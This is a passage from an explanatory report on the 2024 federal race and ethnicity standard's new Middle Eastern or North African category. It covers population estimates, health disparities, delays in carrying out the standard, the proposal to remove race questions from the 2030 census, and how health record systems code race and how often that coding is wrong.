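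The new category will therefore capture immigrants and their children much better than families who have been in the country longer. The number of people counted as MENA will also depend on how agencies handle multiple answers. In the Prolific group, 59 percent ticked only MENA. If an agency moved everyone with several answers into one multiracial group, its MENA row would lose about a third of the people who ticked MENA.

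Maghbouleh and colleagues note that members of these communities worry about the government collecting detailed data on them, given past restrictions on immigration and travel from the region. This worry may also lead some people to avoid the box.

### Between 3.1 and 5.2 million people

Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimate the MENA population for the Pew Research Center from the American Community Survey, which has no MENA box. They count 3,095,000 people in 2024 using only the ancestry question, and 5,197,000 when they also use race, birthplace, language and family relationships. *Pew estimates U.S. Middle Eastern and North African population* (2026), a local news report on the analysis, gives the range as 0.9 to 1.5 percent of the US population.

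The broader method counts people whom the ancestry question misses. For example, it would count a man born in Cairo by his birthplace even if he left that question blank, and it could count his American-born daughter through him. It may also include some people who would never tick a MENA box.

Other researchers have used other definitions. PBS's *What the 2020 census shows us about race and ethnicity* reports that in the 2020 census, more than 3.5 million people gave answers that could count as MENA, alone or combined with another group. The Census Bureau's figures for individual nationalities imply that about 2.5 million of them gave only MENA answers. A brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used ancestry and country of origin to approximate how people would respond to the proposed MENA box.

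| Who counts as MENA | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave only MENA answers on the census race question | 2020 | about 2.5 million |
| People who gave any MENA answer on the census race question | 2020 | more than 3.5 million |
| Ancestry only (Pew) | 2021 | 2.9 million |
| Ancestry and country of origin (Cato) | 2021 | 3.8 million |
| Ancestry, birthplace, language and family relationships (Pew) | 2021 | 4.6 million |
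| Ancestry only (Pew) | 2024 | 3.1 million |
| All of Pew's factors, including race | 2024 | 5.2 million |

The three estimates for 2021 differ by 1.7 million people. The population is growing by any measure and has roughly quadrupled since 1980, but its most recent growth is hard to measure. Between 2021 and 2024, Pew's narrow estimate rose by 168,000 and its broad one by 580,000. Pew used answers to the race question in 2024 but not in 2021, so some of the larger increase may come from the change in method.

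### What health studies find

According to *Improving the Collection of National Health Data*, only two national surveys have allowed estimates of MENA people's health. The American Community Survey covers disability, health insurance and access to care, but no diseases. The National Health Interview Survey covers many conditions, but researchers could use it to study only MENA people born abroad, and a 2019 redesign removed the questions on country of birth.

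*Disparities in Health Insurance Among Middle Eastern and North African American Children* explains how researchers approximate the category. In the interview survey, they select non-Hispanic people who reported their race as White and were born in the "Middle East" or "Africa". They can't use country of birth because the survey releases only ten broad regions to protect confidentiality. In the American Community Survey, they can also use ancestry.

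The interview survey's version leaves out Middle Eastern and North African people who were born in the United States or who gave a race other than White. In the Maghbouleh experiment, about a fifth of the Middle Eastern participants chose Asian or Some Other Race when they had no MENA box. The survey's version also wrongly includes White South Africans, because they were born in "Africa."

Some of the best-known evidence comes from deaths in Michigan, because the state has a large Arab American population. In *Ethnic Inequalities in Mortality*, El-Sayed, Tracy and colleagues (2011) compared about 35,700 Arab Americans with 8.1 million other non-Hispanic White residents. According to a summary by Maghbouleh and colleagues, Arab Americans had a higher risk of death after adjustment for age. Income and education don't obviously explain this, since the Arab American residents had more of both.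 For example, 39 percent of the men had household incomes above $80,000, compared with 30 percent of the other White men.

The finding is somewhat uncertain because death certificates and the census can record the same person differently, as in the earlier American Indian example, and modest errors in either could change the result for a group of only 35,700. The study also covers only Arab Americans in one state around 2000, so it excludes Iranians and may not apply to Egyptians in New Jersey today.

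National studies of immigrants describe these patients differently. *Cardiovascular risk profile of Middle Eastern immigrants living in the United States* compares 886 adults born in the Middle East with 138,892 White adults born in the United States, using interviews from 2012 to 2018. The immigrants were also better educated, but poorer. About 40 percent had low incomes, compared with 23 percent of the White group, and 12.5 percent had no health insurance, compared with 8.2 percent.

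"MENA" patients are richer than White patients in Michigan and poorer in the national survey. The choice of substitute accounts for part of this difference, and place and period may as well. Neither sample represents the whole category. The Michigan study includes people whose families had lived in the country for generations, while the national one consists entirely of immigrants, a third of whom had arrived within the past ten years.

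The definition also changes the size of the sample. *Health information technology use among foreign-born adults* used the same survey but counted people born in "Africa" and added a year of data, and it had 1,264 MENA adults instead of 886. Both samples are small for up to eight years of national interviews, large enough to compare broad averages but probably not to study a rare disease or to analyze Iraqis and Egyptians separately.

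A comparison with other immigrants helps to distinguish the effect of migration from that of being MENA. *Suspected undiagnosed ADRD among Middle Eastern and North African Americans*, a study of older adults and dementia, includes White immigrants from Europe as a third group:

| Older adults | Depressive symptoms | No health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| MENA, born abroad | 37.3% | 2.2% |
| White, born in Europe | 33.5% | 0.7% |
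| White, born in the US | 25.7% | 0.2% |

MENA immigrants were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report depressive symptoms than White people born in the United States, but only 3.8 points more likely than European immigrants. Most of the 11.6-point gap may therefore have to do with being an immigrant. Researchers who compared MENA immigrants only with US-born White people could easily attribute the whole gap to ethnicity.

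MENA men and women also differed in ways that the averages for the whole group don't show. MENA women were more than three times as likely as US-born White women to have little education, and they were more likely to have no usual source of care (14.5 percent versus 6.4 percent). MENA men were less likely than White immigrant men to have little education.

Hospital records could eventually supply much larger numbers, but for now they mostly lack the category. Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes*, analyzed 12 million patients in Epic Cosmos, a database that pools records from health systems using Epic's software. They adopted the seven categories of the 2024 standard but could report results for only six because the database had no data on MENA identity. The White group, with 7.6 million patients, is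 the reference for every other group. It presumably includes most of the MENA patients, but no one can tell from the data how many there are.

### How an average hides a small group

The effect of leaving a small group inside a large one is easy to calculate. Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients recorded as White, and 2,000 of them are MENA. A disease affects 16 percent of the MENA patients and 10 percent of the other 98,000. The system then introduces a form with a MENA box, and all 2,000 MENA patients tick only that box.

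| Recorded group | Patients | Patients with the disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, old form | 100,000 | 10,120 | 10.12% |
| White, new form | 98,000 | 9,800 | 10.00% |
| MENA, new form | 2,000 | 320 | 16.00% |

On the old form, MENA patients make up 2 percent of the White group, so a difference of 6 percentage points raises the White rate by only 0.12 points. Nobody would notice a problem. Even if half of all MENA patients had the disease, the recorded White rate would be 10.8 percent.

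On the new form, a group with a 60 percent higher risk appears, and the disease seems to become slightly less common among White patients, although the patients and their health are the same. A manager who compares the two years might credit a prevention program with the fall from 10.12 to 10.00 percent. Comparisons with other groups also change. If 12 percent of Black patients have the disease, the difference between Black and White patients widens from 1.88 to 2 percentage points.

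In practice, some patients with origins in the region won't tick the MENA box. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 tick it, roughly the share in the 2015 test, and the other 400 tick White. If those who tick MENA are more often recent immigrants with poorer access to care, their disease rate might be 17 percent, while the other 400 have a rate of 12 percent. There are still 320 cases in total, but the hospital would report a MENA rate of 17 percent instead of 16 percent. Data for the new category describe the health of people who choose it, which can differ from the health of everyone with origins in the region.

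Separating the groups also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. A smaller clinic with 2,500 patients recorded as White might have 50 MENA patients, of whom 8 have the disease. That is the same 16 percent, but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percent. The clinic could not tell whether its MENA patients have a higher risk than its White patients. To find out, it would need to combine its data with data from other clinics that ask the question the same way.

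## Whether the new standard is being carried out

The 2024 standard has been the official federal rule since March 28, 2024, but many forms still ask the 1997 questions. Agencies have until September 2029 to change their existing forms. The standard also doesn't guarantee that a form will ask about race, because SPD 15 only governs how agencies ask. The Trump administration has left the standard in force, postponed its use, and proposed to stop asking about race on the 2030 census.

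The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, could end up planning new race categories for data it no longer collects. It must give OMB a plan for its race data by March 2027, but *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes a proposal to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of about 50 million workers.

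### The deadlines

OMB originally gave the EEOC and the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act 18 months to write action plans, and gave all agencies five years to make their data collections comply with the new standard. In September 2025, OMB extended the deadline for the plans by six months and moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029. In March 2026, it extended the deadline for the plans by another year but did not change the compliance deadline. OMB gave no reason for either extension.

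| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 28, 2024 | The 2024 standard takes effect and replaces the 1997 standard |
| September 2025 | OMB moves the plans to March 28, 2026 and full compliance to September 28, 2029 |
| March 2026 | OMB moves the plans to March 28, 2027 |
| May 11, 2026 | The Census Bureau returns the American Community Survey to the 1997 standard |
| September 10, 2026 | The bureau proposes to end race questions on the census |
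| November 2, 2026 | Public comments on the proposal close |
| March 28, 2027 | Agencies' plans are due |
| April 1, 2027 | The list of topics for the 2030 census is due in Congress |
| September 28, 2029 | All federal collections of race data must follow the 2024 standard |

The final deadline for compliance is September 28, 2029. OMB's September 2025 announcement explicitly changed it from March 28, 2029, but the old date still appears on OMB's website for the revision, *U.S. Office of Management and Budget's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, and in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), which gives the new date for the plans but not for compliance.

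The delay to the plans probably matters more than the extra six months. Agencies were supposed to publish the plans, and analysts could have used them to see which surveys would change and when. Now anyone who wants to know when a particular federal file will gain a MENA code has to ask the agency or wait.

### The American Community Survey goes back to 1997

The American Community Survey was going to be the first large survey to use the new question. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Data Democracy in Crisis* describes a plan to start in 2027. The Census Bureau asked the public to comment on a list of codes for sorting the answers in that survey and the 2030 census.

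The bureau still supported the plan in April 2026, according to *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), a report by the political news site Talking Points Memo. On May 11 the bureau dropped the plan in a supplement to a Federal Register listing, writing that it "will use the 1997 standards" in the survey and its Puerto Rico version.

The article's reference to the "scrapping" of SPD 15 overstates what happened. The bureau dropped its plan to use the new standard in one survey. It could ask the old questions in 2027 and 2028 and still meet the compliance deadline.

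But OMB also tells agencies to switch "as soon as possible", and the bureau seems to have been ready. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped create the standard, told Talking Points Memo that the bureau had tested the question for more than a decade and that only a political priority could explain the delay. That is an inference, though the bureau has done little to counter it, and neither the bureau nor OMB responded to the site's requests for comment. A survey agency might reasonably wait if it expected another revision, to avoid changing its questions twice.

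Because of the reversal, researchers will go at least another year without a large national survey that has a MENA box. They will still have to estimate the MENA population from ancestry, birthplace and similar substitutes. A hospital that adopts the seven categories early will have no matching federal count to compare its MENA patients with.

### The proposal for the 2030 census

According to CTData's *Census 2030 Changes to Watch For* (2026), OMB posted the title of a pending census rule on June 25, but not its text. A draft leaked in August, and the Census Bureau published the proposal on September 10 as *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026).

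The proposal has two parts, which the bureau presents as independent. One would stop counting most foreign citizens without a green card as residents for apportionment, the division of House seats among the states. The other would remove race and ethnicity from the census form and from "any other questionnaire used for the enumeration of the population". NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the proposal would also bar a question on sexual orientation.

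None of this repeals SPD 15 or ends the federal collection of race data. The bureau could still ask about race on the American Community Survey and other surveys, and could take it from government records (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The 2030 census falls after the September 2029 deadline, so if it asked about race, it would have to offer the seven categories unless OMB changed its rules again. It would also comply with SPD 15 if it left the question out.

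The bureau extended the comment period from October 13 to November 2. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) puts the total at nearly 150,000. Contreras cites an outside analysis of 52,424 comments published by mid-October, in which 86 percent opposed the proposal. Commenters don't represent the public as a whole, so this mostly shows which side organized. The rule was not yet final when Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* (2026) appeared in December.

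The next fixed date is April 1, 2027, when the administration must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census. Congress has final authority over the count. NPR notes that the plan will likely face lawsuits and that a new president could reverse it in 2029, though one who took office that January would have only about 14 months before the count. The bureau also wants to put the restrictions into the Code of Federal Regulations, whereas in earlier censuses such matters were bureau policy, according to a critique by three census specialists on the Hands Off Our Census page *The proposal* (2026). A new administration would normally need another round of rulemaking to remove them.

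### The argument for a census without race

The bureau argues that the constitutional purpose of the census is apportionment, that race is immaterial to apportionment, and that questions about personal characteristics could distort the count. It concludes that the count should be "colorblind".

#### What the census is for

The bureau calls apportionment the "sole Constitutional purpose" of the census. Most of the replies concern its other uses. The critique on Hands Off Our Census lists schools, roads, hospitals, disaster response and public health monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* explains that health researchers need census counts to calculate death rates. Companies also rely on the counts, and the Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, warns in its *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data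 in 2030 Census* (2026) that the change would "hobble" its industry.

These replies are compatible with the bureau's reading of the Constitution, because a census can have one constitutional purpose and still serve others that Congress finds useful. In defending its new residence rules, the bureau itself quotes a Supreme Court decision that gives Congress "virtually unlimited discretion" over how to conduct the census, and that discretion seems to cover a race question as well. Whether the government ought to use the count for anything beyond apportionment is a question of values that the constitutional text alone doesn't answer.

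Critics also often point out that every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. I don't think this carries much weight.

The Constitution originally had special rules for counting enslaved people and excluded "Indians not taxed", so early censuses needed these distinctions for apportionment. That reason no longer applies, so the case for the question now depends on its present uses.

#### Whether race is immaterial

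The second premise is arithmetically correct, since a state with ten million residents gets the same number of seats whatever their race. But race matters a great deal when states use census figures to draw their districts, and when courts and advocates use those figures to judge whether the districts deny minority voters a fair chance.

Tribal advocates have more specific objections. *What Proposed 2030 Census Changes Could Mean for Native Communities* (Fosha, 2026), written for the Native American Rights Fund, argues that the proposal could make it harder to uphold the United States' legal obligations to tribal nations, protect Native voting rights and direct resources to Native communities. *Tribal Leaders Oppose Proposed Census Changes, Warn of Harm to Native Communities* (Dominguez, 2026) reports similar warnings from tribal leaders. More than 500 tribal leaders attended an online consultation,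 according to *Tribal Leaders Push Back on Proposed Census Changes* (Sobotta, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists notes that some tribal grant programs allocate money by the census count of American Indians and Alaska Natives, so removing the question that produces this count would force those programs to find another formula. The count is an imperfect guide to tribal membership, however, since anyone can tick the box. The government could ask about membership separately, but that would still be the kind of personal question the bureau wants to avoid.

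#### Whether the question distorts the count

The third premise is the most factual. According to Contreras, the bureau argues that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. This is plausible, but the question would affect the total only if it stopped people from returning the form, because someone who skips it is still counted. Many Hispanic respondents in the bureau's 2015 test skipped the race question but still returned the form. The bureau could measure any effect on the total by running a similar experiment on forms with and without the question.

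The bureau also applies the premise unevenly. The Latino civil rights organization MALDEF (2026) points out in its formal comment that the same proposal invites views on a possible question about legal status. NPR reports that the bureau's own research found that a citizenship question would likely make the count less accurate. If personal questions endanger the count, that one seems a much better candidate for removal than the race question.

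#### Whether other data could fill the gap

The bureau expects government records to reduce the need for questions. It already combines records from several sources to assign people a race in administrative data, but Contreras reports that it hasn't explained how it would use this method to produce detailed racial counts for 2030. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then decide people's race, even though OMB prefers that people report it themselves. Most records made under the 1997 standard also have no MENA code for the bureau to copy.

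The American Community Survey could supply some of the missing figures, but it reaches only a sample of households. Grossi notes that most government and private surveys use the census to check and adjust their samples, so census errors would spread to the surveys meant to replace it. The Census Bureau may also publish less detail. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) discusses new limits on the bureau's use of noise infusion, which protects privacy by slightly altering published figures. If the bureau can't alter the figures for a small group, it may have to withhold them.

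### The case against SPD 15 itself

Some of the administration's allies want to go further than the census proposal. On May 26, 2026, two weeks after the Census Bureau's reversal, the Center for Renewing America published a paper against SPD 15. Russell Vought, who founded the think tank, now runs OMB and so oversees the directive. Talking Points Memo quotes the paper at length.

The paper argues that diversity offices can't set racial targets, and states can't defend districts drawn by race, without an official system for sorting people into groups. SPD 15 is that system, and the paper argues that making its categories finer produces more grievances and more programs to address them. The center did not tell Talking Points Memo whether the paper reflects OMB's thinking, so the paper's influence on the agency is unknown.

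Libertarian and conservative groups had already made related arguments. The Cato Institute's *OMB Can Stop Biden's Race Counting* urges OMB to prohibit the collection of racial data to make it harder for regulators to discriminate. America First Legal (2023), a conservative legal group, asked OMB to rescind the directive and argued that its definitions have no rational basis and therefore can't produce accurate data.

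The center is right that racial targets need racial categories, but so does any attempt to find out whether an employer or university discriminates, including against White or Asian applicants. The administration seems to accept this in practice. Starr (2026), in *Race, Race, Go Away*, observes that the administration is demanding extensive racial data from universities while trying to stop collecting such data elsewhere. Starr thinks both efforts are meant to prevent what the administration regards as unfair preferences for minorities.

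The claim that finer categories create grievances is empirical, and the quoted passages contain no evidence for it. It also does little to justify what the Census Bureau did in May, because the 1997 standard also classifies people by race, but less finely.

The economists Lefebvre and Darity (2024) find in *Data Collection Without Definitions* that the directive makes data comparable across the government and beyond, but they see enough problems in its definitions to consider dropping them. Denice Ross, who oversaw the revision as US chief data scientist under President Biden, told Talking Points Memo that its methods would "survive any review". Ross is defending her own work, but others can examine the large experiments behind the new question, which are public.

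Better evidence about the 2024 question would not settle whether the government should classify people by race. Opponents think that sorting people by race wrongs them, even if it is done accurately. Supporters think the government wrongs people when it fails to notice that they are being treated worse.

### Federal health surveys and programs

It is hard to tell which federal health surveys have adopted the new categories, because the plans that would list them aren't due until March 2027. The clearest statement comes from the National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the National Health Interview Survey and compiles the country's birth and death records. Vaughn wrote in *Beyond the Checkbox*, a February 2025 post on the agency's blog, that its reports would keep the previous standard while its surveys moved to the new one. Vaughn also wrote that a plan would be public by September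 28, 2025, but OMB has since postponed that deadline twice.

| Data | Known position |
|---|---|
| National Center for Health Statistics reports | Previous standard during the transition |
| American Community Survey, used for insurance and disability | Switch planned for 2027, then withdrawn |
| Birth and death records | Race still recorded |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a yearly health survey in every state | Race still recorded |
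| State Unintentional Drug Overdose Reporting System | Race still recorded |

The last three rows come from the Federation of American Scientists, which describes race and ethnicity in those systems as intact "for now". It also reports that agencies have begun to remove race questions from some other collections, citing legal interpretations, paperwork and changed priorities. It fears that because other collections follow the census, a census without race would make further removals easier. This is a forecast, but the earlier plan for the 2024 standard relied on the same influence to encourage other collections to adopt it.

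The Medicare agency, CMS, has changed how it handles race data in some of its work. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* quotes a CMS spokesperson as saying that the update "focuses CMS programs on outcomes that improve patient care" and reports the spokesperson's statement that it complies with the law. CMS didn't answer the publication's specific questions about how race data have contributed to medical advances.

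A developer can't reliably infer a federal health file's race and ethnicity categories from its date. A file from 2026 may well follow the 1997 standard, even though OMB replaced that standard in 2024.

### State laws

States can require the new categories in their own data regardless of what federal agencies do. A California law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, will apply to the state's Department of Public Health from January 1, 2028. When the department collects data on ancestry or ethnic origin for its reports on subjects such as major diseases and causes of death, it must use the categories in OMB's "most recent revision". The 2024 revision includes MENA, so as things stand the department would have to offer that category, although the provision doesn't name it.

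The law lets the department keep data in their original form if a federal program dictated the categories or another body collected the data. California's hospital discharge records also go to a different department, HCAI, so the Lebanese patient's record could still reach the state as "White" after 2028.

The reference to OMB's latest revision also means that California's requirement would change if OMB issued a new revision without a MENA category. The Data Equity Coalition, founded by a minority health organization and the BlueCross BlueShield Association, offers other states a model law that avoids this. It lists all seven categories and refers specifically to the March 2024 revision, so a state that adopted it would keep MENA even if OMB dropped the category. Like SPD 15, the model law doesn't require any agency to collect race data. It gives state agencies until September 28, 2029 to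 comply, to match the federal deadline.

A state that switches while federal agencies wait will have trouble exchanging data with them. The coalition warns that such mismatches could force governments to estimate race statistically instead of using people's own answers. California's law also depends on the census, because the department must update its lists of Latino groups, Indigenous nations and Indigenous languages within 18 months of each census release to reflect those the Census Bureau reports. If the 2030 census doesn't ask about race or ethnicity, the department may have no new groups to add.

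## How health records store race and how often they are wrong

A hospital can put the 2024 question on its registration form at any time, but the systems that store and send the answers still largely follow the 1997 standard. They have separate fields for race and Hispanic ethnicity, and most classify Middle Eastern as a subcategory of White.

A health record can have a patient's race wrong or missing for three reasons. The code list may lack the right category, so that a hospital has to record a Lebanese woman as White. Someone may pick the wrong code, or the field may be blank. OMB's revision adds categories, which addresses only the first problem. Studies of health records suggest that wrong and blank entries are common, especially for patients who are neither White nor Black.

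### The code systems behind a race field

The United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) is a federal list of the data that health-record systems should be able to exchange, such as allergies, test results and home addresses. ONC, the office that certifies health-record software, publishes a new version each year. The newest, *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026), still lists race and ethnicity as two separate items and requires both the 1997 version of SPD 15 and a code system from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for each.

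Regulation requires certified software to meet only version 3 of the data standard, not the newest version, according to ASTP/ONC's *Draft United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026). ONC (2026) lets developers upgrade to version 6.

ONC has known for some time that its list does not match OMB's standard. In a comment on ONC's *Race* page, NCQA, a nonprofit that rates health plans, supports ONC's "stated plans" to adopt the 2024 standard and asks it to act well before the compliance deadline. The Data Equity Coalition also wants a single item combining race and ethnicity. But version 7 added 30 items and left race and ethnicity unchanged. ONC plans to release a draft of version 8 in January 2027 and normally publishes final versions in July, so the list will probably not change before mid-2027.

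The CDC system supplies the codes and gives each entry two identifiers (CDC, 2024). One is a permanent number that carries no meaning, such as 2123-8 for Lebanese. The other shows the entry's place in a tree of broader and narrower groups, and it can change when the CDC reorganizes the tree. In the permanent number, the digit after the dash is calculated from the four digits before it. Software can use that digit to catch a mistyped number, but not a valid code entered for the wrong race.

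The CDC wrote in 2024 that version 1.3 did not match the new standard and that it planned to align the codes later. Version 1.4 followed in April 2026, but the changes that CDC (2026) lists concern only the names of American Indian and Alaska Native groups. For example, the general code for "Seminole" was retired because the two Seminole tribes have their own codes. The regulation for certified software still refers to version 1.0, from March 2000.

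The tree already has a code for Middle Eastern patients. In *RaceWhite*, a list from HL7, the organization that writes the main formats for exchanging health records, "Lebanese" falls under "Middle Eastern or North African" (2118-8), which falls under "White" (2106-3). The CDC could therefore match OMB's change by moving this branch out from under "White", and hospitals would not have to change the codes they had stored for Lebanese patients. One commenter on ONC's page argues that existing data would be easy to align for much the same reason.

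That is true only of records that contain a detailed code, and the branch doesn't match OMB's category very well. It includes Afghans, whom OMB gives as an example under Asian. The general code for "Arab" is outside the branch, directly under White, so patients with that code would remain White after the move. HL7's list has no separate codes for Moroccans and Yemenis, both of whom OMB mentions, and Washington State's health department has asked for both to be added.

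US Core is HL7's set of rules for how American systems format the records they exchange. In the draft of its version 10, HL7's *US Core Race Extension* divides the race field into three parts:

- a broad category, which has to come from a list with the five races of the 1997 standard and a few extra codes, such as "Unknown" and HL7's "Other Race"
- any number of detailed CDC codes, which are optional
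- a text description, which is compulsory whenever a system sends the field at all

The current published version, HL7's *USCoreRaceExtension*, uses the same five races. HL7 records ethnicity in a separate field with two categories, Hispanic and not Hispanic. Software makers have to support the broad category and the text but not the detailed codes, so a hospital that receives a record may keep "White" and lose "Lebanese".

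Many researchers convert hospital records again, into the OMOP Common Data Model, a common format that lets them run the same analysis on data from different hospitals. It has one field for a person's race and one for ethnicity, and HL7's description of the ethnicity field allows only "Hispanic" and "Not Hispanic". After the 2024 revision, someone asked on the forum of OHDSI, the research network that maintains the format, whether the single question changed anything. They were told in the thread, *Race and Ethnicity in the OMOP CDM*, that race and ethnicity would stay separate for the time being.

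The single slot causes trouble when patients report several races. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a conversion guide, calls for filling the slot with a code for "more than one race" and storing each race in another table. According to OHDSI's *CDM Table* for data from the health company Optum, Optum picks the race that appears most often for the patient and counts a tie as unknown. A woman who is White and Vietnamese could therefore be recorded in OMOP as multiracial, White, Asian or unknown, depending on who prepared the file.

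### How two patients' answers are stored

Suppose the Lebanese patient tells the clerk that she is Lebanese and not Hispanic. A second patient fills in the 2024 form and ticks only "Hispanic or Latino". The table shows what each system would store if nobody made a mistake. The OMOP row uses the codes for Optum's data.

| System | Lebanese patient | Hispanic-only patient |
|---|---|---|
| USCDI | Race: White, with a finer code for Lebanese. Ethnicity: not Hispanic | Race: nothing. Ethnicity: Hispanic |
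| CDC codes | 2123-8 (Lebanese), a branch of White | An entry in the ethnicity tree and none in the race tree |
| US Core | Category: White. Detailed code: 2123-8, if the software sends it. Text: "Lebanese" | Race: absent or "Unknown". Ethnicity: Hispanic |
| OMOP | Race: 8527 (White). Ethnicity: 38003564 (not Hispanic) | Race: 0 (unknown). Ethnicity: 38003563 (Hispanic) |

The Lebanese patient's answer is lost unless every system along the way keeps the detailed code or the text. Optum's race codes in this example are Asian, Black, White and unknown, none of which records that answer. A researcher who later wants to study MENA patients would have to go back to the hospital's original record.

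The patient who reported only Hispanic gave a complete answer under the 2024 standard. OMOP's list of race codes has no code for that answer, so her race looks missing, and she has the same race code as a patient whom nobody asked.

If a fifth of a hospital's patients are Hispanic and 70 percent of them tick only Hispanic, roughly the share in the Census Bureau's 2015 test, 14 percent of all its patients will have an unknown race in OMOP, even though they all filled in the form. An analyst who measures data quality by the share of unknown values would conclude that the new form had made the hospital's data worse.

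### Epic Cosmos and CHoRUS

Records that hospitals collected under older rules may lack data for the 2024 categories. For example, researchers found no MENA data in Epic Cosmos, a pooled database that is one of the largest sources of health records in the United States. Kukhareva and colleagues report that it holds more than 295 million patient records from over 1,600 hospitals and 37,900 clinics. It even includes health systems in Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, although their study of diabetes used only American ones.

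The study used the seven category names from the 2024 standard but could not adopt much else from it. It counted Hispanic patients of any race only as Hispanic, which OMB no longer allows in federal tables. It also left everyone with more than one race out of its results, because the researchers judged that such a varied group needed a more detailed analysis.

The study also includes no patients with a blank race entry, since the six groups it could report add up to exactly 12,031,927, the total number of patients. Hundreds of hospital systems are very unlikely to have recorded a race for every diabetes patient. More likely, patients without a recorded race were left out before the final count, and the published table doesn't show how many there were.

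Pooled data can also have too many categories. CHoRUS, a project funded by the National Institutes of Health, is assembling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients for AI research. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), who worked with CHoRUS, report in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* that every hospital site used the two standard ethnicity options, but some sites had more than 100 subcategories. Some sites had patients of mixed background choose "multiracial", while others let them tick each race that applied.

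If a hospital recorded only "multiracial," researchers can't tell from its data whether the patient is Black and White or Asian and White. Records differ between hospitals even before researchers merge them, because each hospital has its own menu of race categories.

Hospitals have this freedom partly because the bodies that oversee them allow it. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires them to collect race and ethnicity but only encourages them to use OMB's categories. In the forum thread *Race & ethnicity data*, the OMOP community asked health systems to send in their own codes so that it could add them to its vocabulary in August 2025. This would preserve what each site recorded, but it would not make the codes mean the same thing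 across sites.

### How often the recorded race is wrong

Researchers usually measure accuracy by asking patients for their race and comparing the answers with their records. Two numbers describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of a group's members whom the records place in that group. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom the records correctly leave out of it. Hudson and colleagues report both from a study by Klinger and colleagues, who compared EHRs with patients' own reports:

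| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 70.9% | 98.8% |
| Hispanic | 83.8% | 99.8% |

About 29 percent of the patients who called themselves Black were not recorded as Black, and 16 percent of those who called themselves Hispanic were not recorded as Hispanic. The records rarely listed other patients as Black or Hispanic.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,300 are Black. At these rates, its records would list 922 of them as Black and miss 378. The records would also wrongly list 104 of the other 8,700 patients as Black. The hospital would therefore count 1,026 Black patients instead of 1,300, and about one in ten of the patients it counted would not be Black.

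With a sensitivity of 70.9 percent, the records failed to identify about 29 percent of Black patients as Black. Some of these patients may have had a blank race field rather than a wrong code.

Other studies suggest similar error rates. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a small survey at two New York City clinics, where 33 percent of respondents at one clinic and 22 percent at the other identified themselves differently from the registration database. They also cite a study of patients who had been in two hospitals. White and Black patients usually had the same race in both sets of records, but agreement was very low for every other category. When the records conflict, at least one is probably wrong, but matching records aren't necessarily right, because two clerks may make the same mistake.

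Error rates differ by group. A review by Johnson and colleagues, summarized by Hudson and colleagues, found that most databases misclassified Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients at the highest rates. Hispanic patients had more wrong or incomplete entries than White and Black patients did. EHR data were also worse than disease registry data, possibly because hospitals built EHRs for billing and daily care instead of research.

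In a New York City healthcare system with 2.5 million patients, 66.5 percent of those who recorded their own race and ethnicity chose different categories from the ones in their EHR, according to an earlier study that Tsalidis and colleagues cite. If every mismatch is an error, about two thirds of these patients' records were wrong.

That reading may be wrong, because the same study found that 57.9 percent of all the system's patients had no race or ethnicity in their records, and Tsalidis and colleagues don't explain whether they counted a blank as a different category. If they did, and if the patients who answered had blanks as often as everyone else, then blanks would account for 57.9 of the 66.5 percentage points, and only the remaining 8.6 percent of patients would have a wrong code. That would be about one in five of the 42.1 percent who had a code.

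If the 66.5 percent figure excludes blanks, about two out of three recorded races were wrong. The lower estimate seems more plausible because it is much closer to the results from the two clinics and from Klinger and colleagues. The 66.5 percent figure is still a fair measure of how often the system's records failed to match what patients said about themselves, but quoting it as the share of wrong entries may overstate that share by a factor of three.

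Some mismatches are not mistakes at all, because people's own answers change. Hudson and colleagues cite an analysis by Agadjanian of five panel surveys, which asked the same American adults about their race several years apart. The share who changed their answer depended heavily on the first one:

| First answer | Later gave a different answer |
|---|---|
| White | 4% |
| Black | about 4% |
| Asian | 12% |
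| Hispanic | 20% |
| Mixed race | 52% |
| Other | 73% |

A record that was right when the clerk made it can therefore be out of date. This could account for much of the 16 percent of Hispanic patients that Klinger's records missed, but not much of the 29 percent of Black patients, whose answers are about as stable as those of White people. Those misses are more likely due to wrong or blank entries.

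For people who first answered "mixed race" or "other", a single recorded race does not reliably predict what they would report a few years later, even if the hospital asked carefully. No form can fix this, but a hospital can reduce the effect by asking again from time to time.

### Which patients have no race on record

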